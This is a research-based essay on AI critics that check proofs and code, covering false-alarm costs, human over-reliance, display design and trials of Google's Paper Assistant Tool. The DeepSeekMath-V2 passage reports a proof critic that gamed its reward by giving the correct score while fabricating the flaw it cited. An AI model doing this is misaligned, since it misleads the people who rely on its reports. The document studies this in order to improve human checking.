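Experts' sense of responsibility may matter as much as their knowledge. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, so careful pilots may simply have been more likely to say they felt accountable.

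The pilots also tended to remember seeing signals that had not been there but would have fitted their expectations. If the same happens with proofs, a referee may sincerely report having checked a step after only reading the critic's comment on it. To find out, an experimenter would need a record of what the referee looked at or wrote down.

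## What false alarms cost the checker

A checker can avoid trusting the critic too much by testing every flag before accepting it. This takes time, because dismissing a false alarm means working out why the step is sound. Longer derivations also have more sound steps that the critic could flag by mistake.

Take a derivation with 40 sound steps and a critic that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

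1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

A critic that is right about 98 sound steps in every 100 therefore objects to at least one step in more than half of the correct derivations of this length. The chance of at least one false alarm is 18% for a correct derivation of ten steps and 98% for one of 200 steps, which gets four false alarms on average. To keep that chance down to 10% over 200 steps, the critic could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 1,900.

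In practice, a critic's false alarms are not fully independent. A critic that misreads a symbol may flag every step where it appears. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they fall on fewer derivations, and the checker can often dismiss a whole group at once.

Some methods deliberately run many checks on each proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes one that examines a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. Over n rounds this can take 2ⁿ − 1 checks, or 63 for six rounds. If each of those 63 checks independently had a 2% chance of a false objection, the method would reject 72% of correct proofs. Correct proofs also tend to go through the most checks, because the method stops checking a proof once it finds an error.

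### The price of finding one error

Suppose one derivation in five contains one real error, and the critic flags the error 80% of the time. The critic then produces an average of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 true flags and about 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 false ones per derivation. Precision is 0.16/0.96, or about 17%. If the checker spends ten minutes on each flag, finding each real error takes about an hour.

In general, if b is the base rate, r the critic's recall, n the number of sound steps and f the false-alarm rate per step,

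precision = br / (br + nf).

The false flags hardly change with the base rate, but the true flags are proportional to it.

| Derivations with an error | True flags per 100 derivations | False flags per 100 derivations | Precision | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 80 | 2% | 8.5 hours |
| 5% | 4 | 80 | 5% | 3.5 hours |
| 20% | 16 | 80 | 17% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 40 | 80 | 33% | 30 minutes |
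| 90% | 72 | 80 | 47% | 21 minutes |

Work on improving a critic should therefore start with reducing its false alarms. In the 20% row, raising recall from 80% to 100% would only cut the time from 60 minutes to 50, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would cut it to about 23 minutes.

The ten minutes are an assumption. A checker can dismiss a bad counterexample in one minute, but a flag on an exchange of limit and integral may require reading most of the proof. An hour per error may also be less time than checking every step by hand would take. The annotators who labelled Hard2Verify needed roughly 16 minutes per step, so at their pace a single 40-step derivation would take more than ten hours.

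Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI weigh these costs against each other for a tool that reviews code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the tool to report a problem only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If S is what a correct report saves, V the cost of checking it and F the further damage from a false alarm, a report with probability p of being correct is worth

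pS − V − (1 − p)F.

A flag saves time on average when p > (V + F)/(S + F). If V is ten minutes and F is five, a flag that could save two hours is worth showing if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. A flag that could save only 12 minutes needs a chance of about 88%. The critic in the example, with 17% precision, would be worth using for serious errors but would waste time on small ones. F can be far more than five minutes, for instance if a false alarm leads a referee to reject a correct paper or an author to replace a sound step with a wrong one.

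### A hundred issues for one error

Running a critic several times finds more errors but also gives the checker more to read. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, illustrate this with a model that reports ten possible issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. After ten passes, a person has to sift through about 100 issues to find the critical one, which would take almost 17 hours at ten minutes per issue.

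If ten passes are independent and each has a 10% chance of finding a critical issue, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the other 35% of cases, the checker reads all 100 reported issues, finds nothing critical, and still can't conclude that the paper is correct.

Jayaram and colleagues add that repeated passes significantly reduce precision. In their example, though, the ratio doesn't change, since one pass yields on average 0.1 critical issues out of ten, which is also one in a hundred. Precision falls when later passes find the same real error but raise new false alarms. If a critic finds an error in 60% of passes and raises two new false alarms each time, precision is 23% after one pass (0.6 out of 2.6). After ten passes it is about 5%, because the checker has one real error and 20 false alarms.

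Tests on proofs show the same tendency. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran critics up to eight times on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed an error. With more runs, recall rose and precision fell. Even after eight runs, the critics missed roughly 40% of the disclosed errors and raised several flags per paper that matched none of them. Some of these unmatched flags may have been right, since authors don't disclose every mistake.

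The checker can also make mistakes when sorting true flags from false ones. Suppose they accept 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones. From 99 false flags and one true one, they would accept on average about five false flags and 0.9 true ones, so only about 15% of the flags they accept would be right. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of using language models in economic theory, calls this sorting "a point of failure" and acknowledges not having measured it.

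### Precision when people checked the flags

Researchers measure recall more often than precision because they can plant errors and count how many the critic finds. To measure precision, experts have to judge every flag by hand, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) points out.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps, and tables that contradict the text. Across 2,500 papers, it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in the mathematics. The researchers then randomly chose 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and examined all 316 reported mistakes in them. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

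This is far above the 17% in the worked example, but the number of false alarms is similar. The researchers rejected 53 flags, or about 0.9 per paper, compared with 0.8 per derivation in the example. Precision was high because the papers contained many mistakes, with more than four confirmed per paper. Most were minor. The researchers judged 86 substantive, meaning that they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. A referee who cared only about those would have found 27% of the flags useful.

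The 83.2% may also be somewhat too high. The people who judged the flags had built the checker, and the sample left out papers without a potentially serious flag. Those papers may contain fewer real mistakes, so including them could lower the precision.

To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them overall and two thirds of those in mathematics and formulas. The two measurements come from different papers, so they don't describe one critic's performance on a single batch.

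The false alarms mostly came from unusual notation or badly extracted text. One paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported that Z was not a probability vector, perhaps because the letter usually means something else. In another paper, the software that read the PDF dropped a square root, so a correct bound that shrank like 1/√n appeared to shrink like 1/n. A lost bar had similarly caused a false objection to one of OpenAI's proofs. The researchers found extraction faults fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation.

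The closest comparison for research proofs uses referees' reports. Barkallah and colleagues took 16 model-written proofs on which expert referees had agreed, and used the referees' 24 objections as the list of real errors. In a single run, their method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while a model that simply read the whole proof found 54% with 76% precision. They used another language model to match flags to the referees' objections.

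Thirteen of the 16 proofs were flawed, so this precision wouldn't carry over to a batch of mostly correct ones. The figures imply about 16 true flags and five false ones. If only one proof in ten were flawed, and false flags were equally common on correct and flawed proofs, precision would fall below 30%.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that mathematical flags are less reliable than others. The benchmark tested several AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were judged clearly false. For the leading models' mathematical flags, the share was 30% on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning, compared with 3% for flags on general issues.

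The 67% is hard to reconcile with Bianchi and colleagues' results, which also come from machine-learning papers. The two studies used different systems and checked the flags differently. Zubeldia and colleagues checked these flags with the mathematics module of their own AI reviewer, not with people. The module tests formulas with computer algebra, which works well for a wrong sign, but an objection to the logic of an argument may be hard to turn into a formula.

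They also found that the percentage of false flags can rise even when the checker has fewer flags to read and fewer false ones to dismiss. More detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's flags on the machine-learning papers from 131 to 69 and the clearly false ones from 12 to nine, so the clearly false share rose from 9% to 13%.

Scoring rules can also hide false alarms. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of how well models verify proofs, tells its grader not to count as false any issue raised after the first fatal error. This avoids arguments about steps that depend on a mistake, but a checker who reads the critic's whole report still has to deal with those flags.

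### False claims and trivial complaints

A flag can waste the checker's time even if it is correct. OpenAI separates "nitpicks", which are small, unhelpful complaints, from problems the critic made up. The earlier flag on dividing by x² + 1 was false. A flag noting that the writer used n for two unrelated quantities in separate lemmas is correct, but the proof may be perfectly clear.

When a critic makes a false claim, the checker has to refute it, and may fail and reject a sound step. A nitpick, such as a correctly reported misprint, usually takes seconds to confirm and doesn't affect the verdict, but 20 of them can make the checker miss the one flag that matters. If nitpicks count as correct, a critic could also raise its measured precision by reporting more misprints.

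Whether a complaint is trivial depends on what the checker needs. An author preparing a final version wants to know about a missing absolute value sign, while a referee deciding whether the theorem holds may not. *Theorist Toolbox* describes false positives that include mismatched conventions and demands for needless generality. A demand for generality may be mathematically correct. A theorem proved for continuous functions might hold for a larger class, but that doesn't make its proof wrong.

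Labelling each flag as serious or minor would help, provided the critic can tell which is which. Of the 86 confirmed mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues considered substantive, their checker had labelled 62 as substantive. A person who read only the flags with that label would have missed the other 24, or 28%. One of these was a corollary stating that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite, which is false because the product need not be symmetric. The checker explained the mistake correctly but called it minor.

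### Filtering the flags

Developers can raise precision by withholding doubtful flags, but some of the withheld flags will be right. CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic of 2024, made this an adjustable choice. As McAleese and colleagues describe, the procedure forced the model to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, generated four versions, and kept the two that scored best on a model of human preferences. It repeated this for four rounds, which produced 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the critique with the highest value of

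preference score + weight × number of quoted passages.

At a low weight, the procedure chose short critiques with few invented problems, and raising the weight led it to choose longer ones that caught more bugs but also made more false claims. Across the four settings, critiques averaged between two and five quoted passages. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which setting was best for the people using the critic, because comparing them properly would have required collecting a separate set of training data for each.

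A second approach is to have another model test each flag. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a proof critic, which they first rewarded for giving a proof the same score as an expert did. They noticed that the critic could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the flaw it reported. They therefore had experts grade the critic's analyses, trained a second model to predict these grades, and multiplied the critic's reward by the grade the second model predicted. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores remained as accurate as before.

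This suggests that precision can improve without lowering recall, but the evidence is limited. The grades came from the same second model that the critic was trained to satisfy, so part of the rise may reflect that model's preferences. Accurate scores are also weak evidence that the critic identified individual errors correctly, because a proof with two fatal errors gets a score of zero whether the critic reports both or only one.

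Suppose a second model removes three quarters of the false flags and a tenth of the true ones in the worked example. Each derivation then has an average of 0.144 true flags and 0.2 false ones. Precision rises from 17% to 42%, and the checking time per error found falls from 60 minutes to 24. Recall falls from 80% to 72%. The gain will be smaller if both models make the same mistakes. For instance, a second model that reads the same badly extracted text will also flag the square root as missing.

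Merging duplicates saves reading time without deliberately discarding any claim. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into overlapping segments, has separate model calls review them, and then combines the reports. The last stage merges repeated issues and searches the web to catch invented theorems and references. Merging does not remove a false alarm that several reviews share, and a careless merge could combine two different objections to the same lemma and lose one of them.

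Jayaram and colleagues report that the tool found 26 of 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers, while a single call to the same model found 16. They don't report the tool's precision on this test, so we can't tell how many flags a person would have had to read. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints from conference authors who tried earlier versions, and only 56% of those surveyed at a theory conference found the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

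Giving the critic better information can prevent false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms about program changes and caught more critical problems when it could read the rest of the code and run it. The equivalent for a derivation is to show the critic the assumptions a step relies on. Barkallah and colleagues do this by having a model rewrite a proof as small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checking each module separately. On the competition proofs in Hard2Verify, this method produced 28% fewer false flags per proof over eight runs than reading the whole proof, and both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps.

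A critic's intended use affects how many false alarms its developers will accept. Trębacz and colleagues accepted over-sensitive critics for training models, but gave up some recall in the version that people use. A critic built for training may therefore raise too many false alarms for a human checker. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned only to detect errors led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The researchers had to search for a new combination of prompts before the models could serve as general judges.

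### Alarms that cry wolf

A false alarm can also make people less likely to respond to the next alarm, including a real one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described this in *Cry Wolf* (1984) as a warning system's loss of credibility when the danger doesn't arrive.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Students performed a tracking task while watching for faults in a simulated system, helped by an automated aid prone to one or the other. False alarms harmed their overall performance more than misses did. False alarms affected both compliance (responding when the aid raises an alarm) and reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent), while misses seemed to affect only reliance.

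If checkers behave the same way, a critic that raises many false alarms will lead them to dismiss true flags too quickly. They may also be less reassured when the critic doesn't flag a step and read unflagged steps more carefully, which would take longer but reduce omission errors.

No published experiment seems to have tested how false alarms affect people checking mathematical derivations. For code, Trębacz and colleagues say that people bypass noisy tools, and they designed their reviewer to limit noise. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, so they were still paying attention to it, but the reason is unclear without a noisier version for comparison.

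The effect could be weaker for critiques of derivations than for simple alarms, because a critique gives reasons. A checker who has dismissed nine flags can still see that the tenth contains a valid counterexample, if they read it. On the other hand, checkers discover a critic's false alarms more easily than its misses. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback went on following a bad assistant, but a checker who refutes a flag gets feedback that the critic was wrong.

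Some loss of trust is also reasonable, since at 17% precision a checker who dismisses a flag unread will be right five times out of six. To find out whether checkers become too distrustful, researchers could give two groups the same derivation with the same correct flag, after one group had worked through mostly correct flags and the other through mostly false ones. They would need to record both whether each person tested the flag and whether they accepted it, because someone who tests a correct flag and wrongly rejects it has made a mathematical mistake, which a more precise critic might not prevent.

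## How the display changes the checking

The time a checker needs to test a flag depends partly on the display. A checker who can see which earlier lines a step uses may finish in a minute, but one who has to search for those lines may give up and accept the flag without testing it. Designers can change how the derivation looks, which steps the checker has to judge, and when the critic's assessment appears.

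### One solution in four layouts

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of layout alone. Undergraduates at two American universities checked four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four layouts, with no time limit, and said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The researchers planted nine kinds of error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

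The baseline was ordinary text. A second layout showed one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. A third turned each step into a line of pseudo-code, and a fourth drew the quantities as boxes joined by arrows. The last three also put the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
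|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The 125 students gave more accurate verdicts and were better at finding the faulty step with each of the three new layouts than with plain text, but no two layouts differed significantly in checking time. Students also preferred the new layouts. They rated the graph highest for understanding the solution and spotting errors, but the one-step layout was their top choice for studying.

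The verdict figures are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything incorrect would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Finding the faulty step is a better measure, since someone who rejected everything and picked a step at random would have found it only 14% to 25% of the time. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there are about 31 judgements of correct solutions per layout, too few to tell whether the graph makes people reject correct work more often. That error matters a great deal when most of the derivations being checked are correct.

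The paper also reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different measures would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The evidence for the new layouts comes from comparisons between pairs of layouts, which have separate values. For the one-step layout, these comparisons are only just significant, with p = 0.047 for verdicts and 0.045 for finding the faulty step.

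The new layouts changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. The summary of key numbers may have helped because a student can compare it with the numbers in the solution. It is harder to explain how the colours could have helped, since the highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested on arithmetic made students accept more wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhou's students had to name the faulty step, which made them look at each step, while Nguyen's students only had to judge the answer.

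Zhou and colleagues didn't give anyone a critic. If a critic had already named the faulty step, much of the graph's advantage in finding it might disappear, but the graph could still help a checker test whether the critic was right. In the student's derivation about x and y, the only arrow into step 5 would come from x ≤ 4 ≤ y. A checker who sees this can try x = 0 and y = 4 without rereading the first three steps.

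Someone has to work out which arrows to draw between the steps of a long proof. If a model draws them and leaves one out, a justified step will look like a gap in the proof.

### Choosing which steps to ask about

Even with a better layout, the checker still has to read every step. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MathEye, a system that picks out a few claims and asks a person only about those.

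MathEye starts with a Lean proof drafted by a language model. These drafts often have a sensible outline but fail on details. MathEye replaces each failing part with a placeholder, so Lean can check the rest of the argument as if that part were proved. MathEye then maps which claims follow from which others and searches for a set of unproved claims that would be enough to prove the theorem. A person sees each of these claims as a yes/no question in ordinary notation, with a list of the assumptions that apply.

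One of the paper's examples concerns an odd function f with a continuous derivative. The draft fails to prove that f(0) = 0, and also that the integral of f′ from 0 to x is f(x) − f(0). Together these give

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ f′(t) dt,

and this is the only claim that MathEye asks about. Chen and colleagues assign the two smaller claims costs of 1 and 2, or 3 in total, and the combined claim a cost of 2.

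The system looks for the cheapest set of questions, which isn't always the smallest. Asking about the whole theorem would take just one question, but a very hard one. The formula that MathEye minimises is roughly

average difficulty of the questions + weight × (number of questions / number of claims in the proof).

The difficulty score combines a model's estimate with the size of the Lean statement. The formula takes an average, so the two smaller claims in the example would score 1.5 and the combined claim 2. A single question about the combined claim therefore ranks better than two separate questions only if the formula gives enough weight to the number of questions.

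Choosing questions this way reduced their number by 55%, from 416 to 187, on 30 theorems from graduate qualifying examinations. The median theorem needed five questions and about three minutes of a person's time. People averaged about 31 seconds per question.

The participants were undergraduate and graduate mathematics students, though the paper doesn't give their number. They had to say whether they could prove the claim, but didn't have to write the proof down. Some claims were trivial, such as the claim that a set of exactly five points in the plane is finite. A Lean draft can fail on a detail like this, which a person can settle at a glance.

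If a student wrongly answers yes, MathEye records the false claim as an assumption, and Lean accepts whatever follows from it. For example, if the question about f had left out the condition that f is odd, the claim would be false for the constant function f = 1, whose derivative integrates to 0. A student who recognised the fundamental theorem of calculus could still easily say yes within 31 seconds. If one claim in 20 were false and students accepted them all, a theorem with six questions would have at least one false assumption about 26% of the time.

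With the students' answers, MathEye completed 28 of the 30 theorems, while five automated systems together completed nine. This is weak evidence of how well the students judged the claims, because MathEye would probably have completed at least as many if every answer had been yes. Chen and colleagues report how long the answers took but not how many were right.

The list of assumptions may be the most useful part for someone checking an ordinary proof, since they can't settle some flags without knowing what the writer has already proved. Lean keeps an exact record of this. A critic that reads ordinary text would have to compile the list itself, and if it left something out, the checker could wrongly call a later step unjustified.

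### Judging before the critic does

Over-trust is harder to fix than a bad layout. One remedy is to delay the advice so that people think about the problem first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after either answering on their own, clicking a button, or waiting 30 seconds. The three kinds of delay gave similar results, so the figures below combine them.

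| | No AI | Advice at once | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Delaying the advice helped people resist bad suggestions, although they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The delay didn't raise overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, so people probably resisted some good suggestions too.

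People rated the delayed versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but didn't like them significantly less. Those who enjoy effortful thinking did like the delayed versions less, although they gained the most from them.

Committing to an answer first doesn't remove the influence of the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment, saw the AI's, and then moved about halfway towards it on average. The effect was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible for a numerical estimate if the other estimate is about as good as one's own, but a checker deciding whether step 7 follows from step 6 has no halfway answer to choose.

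*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from emergency medicine, where people made decisions under a countdown and a recommendation appeared partway through. In 58 decisions, they had already chosen an answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer in only two. In 12 others, they chose only after seeing the wrong recommendation, and six of those choices were wrong. The numbers are small, and people may have been slower on the harder cases. In another 31 decisions, they had moved on before the recommendation appeared, so a correct one couldn't have helped them either.

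Reading a long derivation unaided before seeing the critic's comments uses up the time the critic was supposed to save. Committing to a verdict on each lemma before opening the critic's comments on it would take less time. Students may also learn more by trying first. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues gave 1,200 people practice problems and found that a model's explanations helped most when people had attempted the problem beforehand. They measured what people learned, not how well they checked anyone's work.

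### Evidence without a verdict

A critic can also show the checker where to look without giving a verdict. The worry behind this design is that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested different displays on people checking facts in sentences that Google's Gemini models had written. A fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checking model was least confident. The model was right on only about 60% of them, while unaided people were right on 69.3%.

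Search results with selected quotations raised people's accuracy to 73.3%, and no other display improved it significantly. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people with the quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no measurable harm, with people who had them scoring 64.0% and unaided people scoring 61.5%.

Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working without help. Showing only the overall verdict did not cause significant over-reliance. Showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt.

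Withholding the verdict therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points on the sentences the model had right. The experiment compared the displays on accuracy, so it doesn't show which was fastest or which people preferred.

In a later round, when people from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Professional checkers might likewise get no benefit from a display that helps beginners.

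A critic for derivations could write "step 7 uses the bound from step 3" and quote both lines, without saying whether the step holds. But if it comments only on steps it considers wrong, checkers will soon take every comment to mean the step is wrong. To prevent this, it would also have to comment on some sound steps, which would take more of the checker's time.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried a milder form of withholding. Their 400 participants answered questions, including difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could answer again. The researchers made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong. Participants got 36.0% of these questions right at first and 46.1% after the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the correct answer every time either they or the model had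 given it.

One group received advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. These people rejected wrong advice more often, but they took significantly longer and seemed to follow right advice less often. A fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information was the only change that significantly improved their ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. It helped only on the logic questions, not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The reminder takes seconds to read, but Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it if they see it every day.

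### Smaller questions

Splitting the work into subtasks gives the checker something specific to decide. A review that Jain and colleagues cite found that people and AI work together better when the AI does part of a task rather than all of it. They also cite an experiment in which a multi-step workflow reduced over-reliance on the AI but may have led people to rely on it too little.

The kind of question people are asked affects how much they over-rely on a model. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review a model's plan for a piece of writing before judging the draft. Some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some answered both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't add to mental effort.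 Asking both kinds was no better and possibly worse. In interviews, though, people said the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a designer following users' preferences would have picked the less effective version.

A writing plan differs greatly from a proof, but questions about assumptions suit mathematics well. For the step "x² ≤ 4x, so x ≤ 4", a display could show the question "What does dividing by x assume about x?" before it shows the critic's comment. A checker who answers "that x is positive" has found the gap without the critic's help. Answering the same question at all 200 steps of a proof would be too tedious, so someone would still have to choose where to ask it.

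Questions about single steps also can't reveal a missing case, so one of the questions has to be whether the cases cover everything.

### Showing confidence

A critic could show a confidence level for each flag and let the checker decide which to pursue, instead of filtering out the doubtful ones. The evidence on confidence displays is mixed.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a language model to research products, and some saw colours marking low-confidence information. This simple change to the display helped those people notice substantially more of the wrong information and make better decisions, while most other measures stayed the same.

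Other experiments found less benefit. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect of the three changes and lowered people's opinion of the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues found that a verdict shown with a confidence score caused over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly accurate.

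These results make more sense when we consider what each confidence signal referred to. In the product experiment, the colours could mark a specific figure that a person could look up. Jain and colleagues attached the score to a whole verdict, which gave people a reason to accept or reject it but nothing to check. Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability in a sound argument because other wordings would also fit, and "therefore" can have a probability near one in front of a false conclusion. On a derivation, a confidence score would probably help most if it showed which part of a flag was doubtful, such as whether an earlier lemma supplies the missing bound.

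### Planting known errors

An employer can also plant errors and see whether checkers find them. Jones and colleagues' results suggest this might reduce over-trust, since people in their study learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they found out the right answers. No published trial seems to have tested this remedy on people checking derivations with a critic.

A trial of how the display affects checking would need to include both a planted error that the critic doesn't flag, to show whether the checker still reads unflagged steps, and a false flag on a correct step, to show whether the checker tests the critic's flags. The checker would also have to learn soon afterwards which steps were wrong.

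Measuring a checker's miss rate with planted errors takes a lot of time if the derivations are hard. The annotators of Hard2Verify needed about 90 minutes per solution. At that pace, ten solutions with one planted error each would take a checker 15 hours. Even then, a checker who missed five of the ten errors could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Short extracts would take less time, but they can't test whether someone remembers an assumption from twenty pages earlier.

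Planting errors often would also lead checkers to expect more errors than their real work contains, so they might start rejecting correct steps. Checkers may resent the tests, though nobody appears to have measured this.

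## Authors checking their own proofs before submission

Authors are better placed than most checkers to use an AI critic because they already know the argument. When the critic flags a step as unjustified, a referee may have to reread most of the proof to find out whether an earlier bound justifies it. The author either remembers proving the bound and can dismiss the flag at once, or realises that they never proved it.

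The author is also the person who can decide how to fix a real error. If a theorem fails for n = 2, the author can exclude that case, change a definition or look for another proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that translates papers into Lean to show authors the gaps in their proofs. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. They leave repairs to the author because the right repair depends on what the author intends.

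An error is easier to fix before submission than afterwards, when it can force a retraction, as it did for Jordan Ellenberg and his co-authors. Even a false alarm can help at this stage. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, suggest that authors ask themselves why they disagree with a comment, since adding a sentence of justification may stop a reviewer from raising the same objection.

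Authors who know their argument well may read what they meant to write instead of what is on the page. They may also dismiss a correct flag from the critic because they are sure the theorem is true. If a model wrote part of the proof, they may know that part no better than a referee does.

### How Google's Paper Assistant Tool works

Much of the evidence on authors comes from trials of Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which reviews whole papers in mathematics and computer science. As Jayaram and colleagues describe it, the tool works in four stages:

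1. A model groups the pages into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages don't have to be consecutive, so a theorem on page 4 and its proof in an appendix can go together.
2. The same model gives each segment a light, medium or high computing budget, depending on how dense and complex it is.
3. Separate review agents, built on Google's Gemini models, each check one segment in depth. They also receive the full paper, so they can look up a definition from another segment.
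4. A final model combines the reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google search to catch invented papers and theorems.

The design addresses two problems that simpler methods have. A single model call can run out of room for its reasoning before checking every proof in a long paper. Many separate calls may all concentrate on the same pages, and they also produce the hundred or so issues described earlier. The tool doesn't rate papers or recommend whether to accept them.

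Authors in the first trial used an earlier version of the tool, which checked only mathematical rigour. According to *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025), this version explored several lines of reasoning at once and combined them. Authors received a summary of their paper, a list of possible mistakes, often arranged by lemma or theorem, and a list of minor corrections. The four-stage version came with the second trial, when Google extended the tool to check experiments and other parts of machine-learning papers.

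### The trials at STOC and ICML

The first trial, in autumn 2025, was for authors submitting to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The second, in January 2026, was for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and covered about 4,500 papers. Authors chose whether to take part, and only they saw the feedback, so a false alarm couldn't influence reviewers.

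Jayaram and colleagues surveyed the authors afterwards.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback improved the paper's clarity | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or all factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool found a substantive gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
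| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | – | 31% |

At STOC, 92.7% of authors found the AI feedback helpful, but only 55.8% found it mostly or all factual. If the same people answered both questions, at least 36% found it helpful without rating it mostly or all factual. This fits the idea that authors can tolerate many false alarms because they can dismiss them easily.

At STOC, about 14 people (11.6%) reported a substantive gap, meaning an error in a theoretical result that took more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues consider this high, since reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full and would probably have missed many of these errors. If each author spent an hour reading the feedback and checking the problems it flagged, that comes to between eight and nine hours of work for each substantive gap reported. The hour is a guess, because the published results don't include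 how long authors spent.

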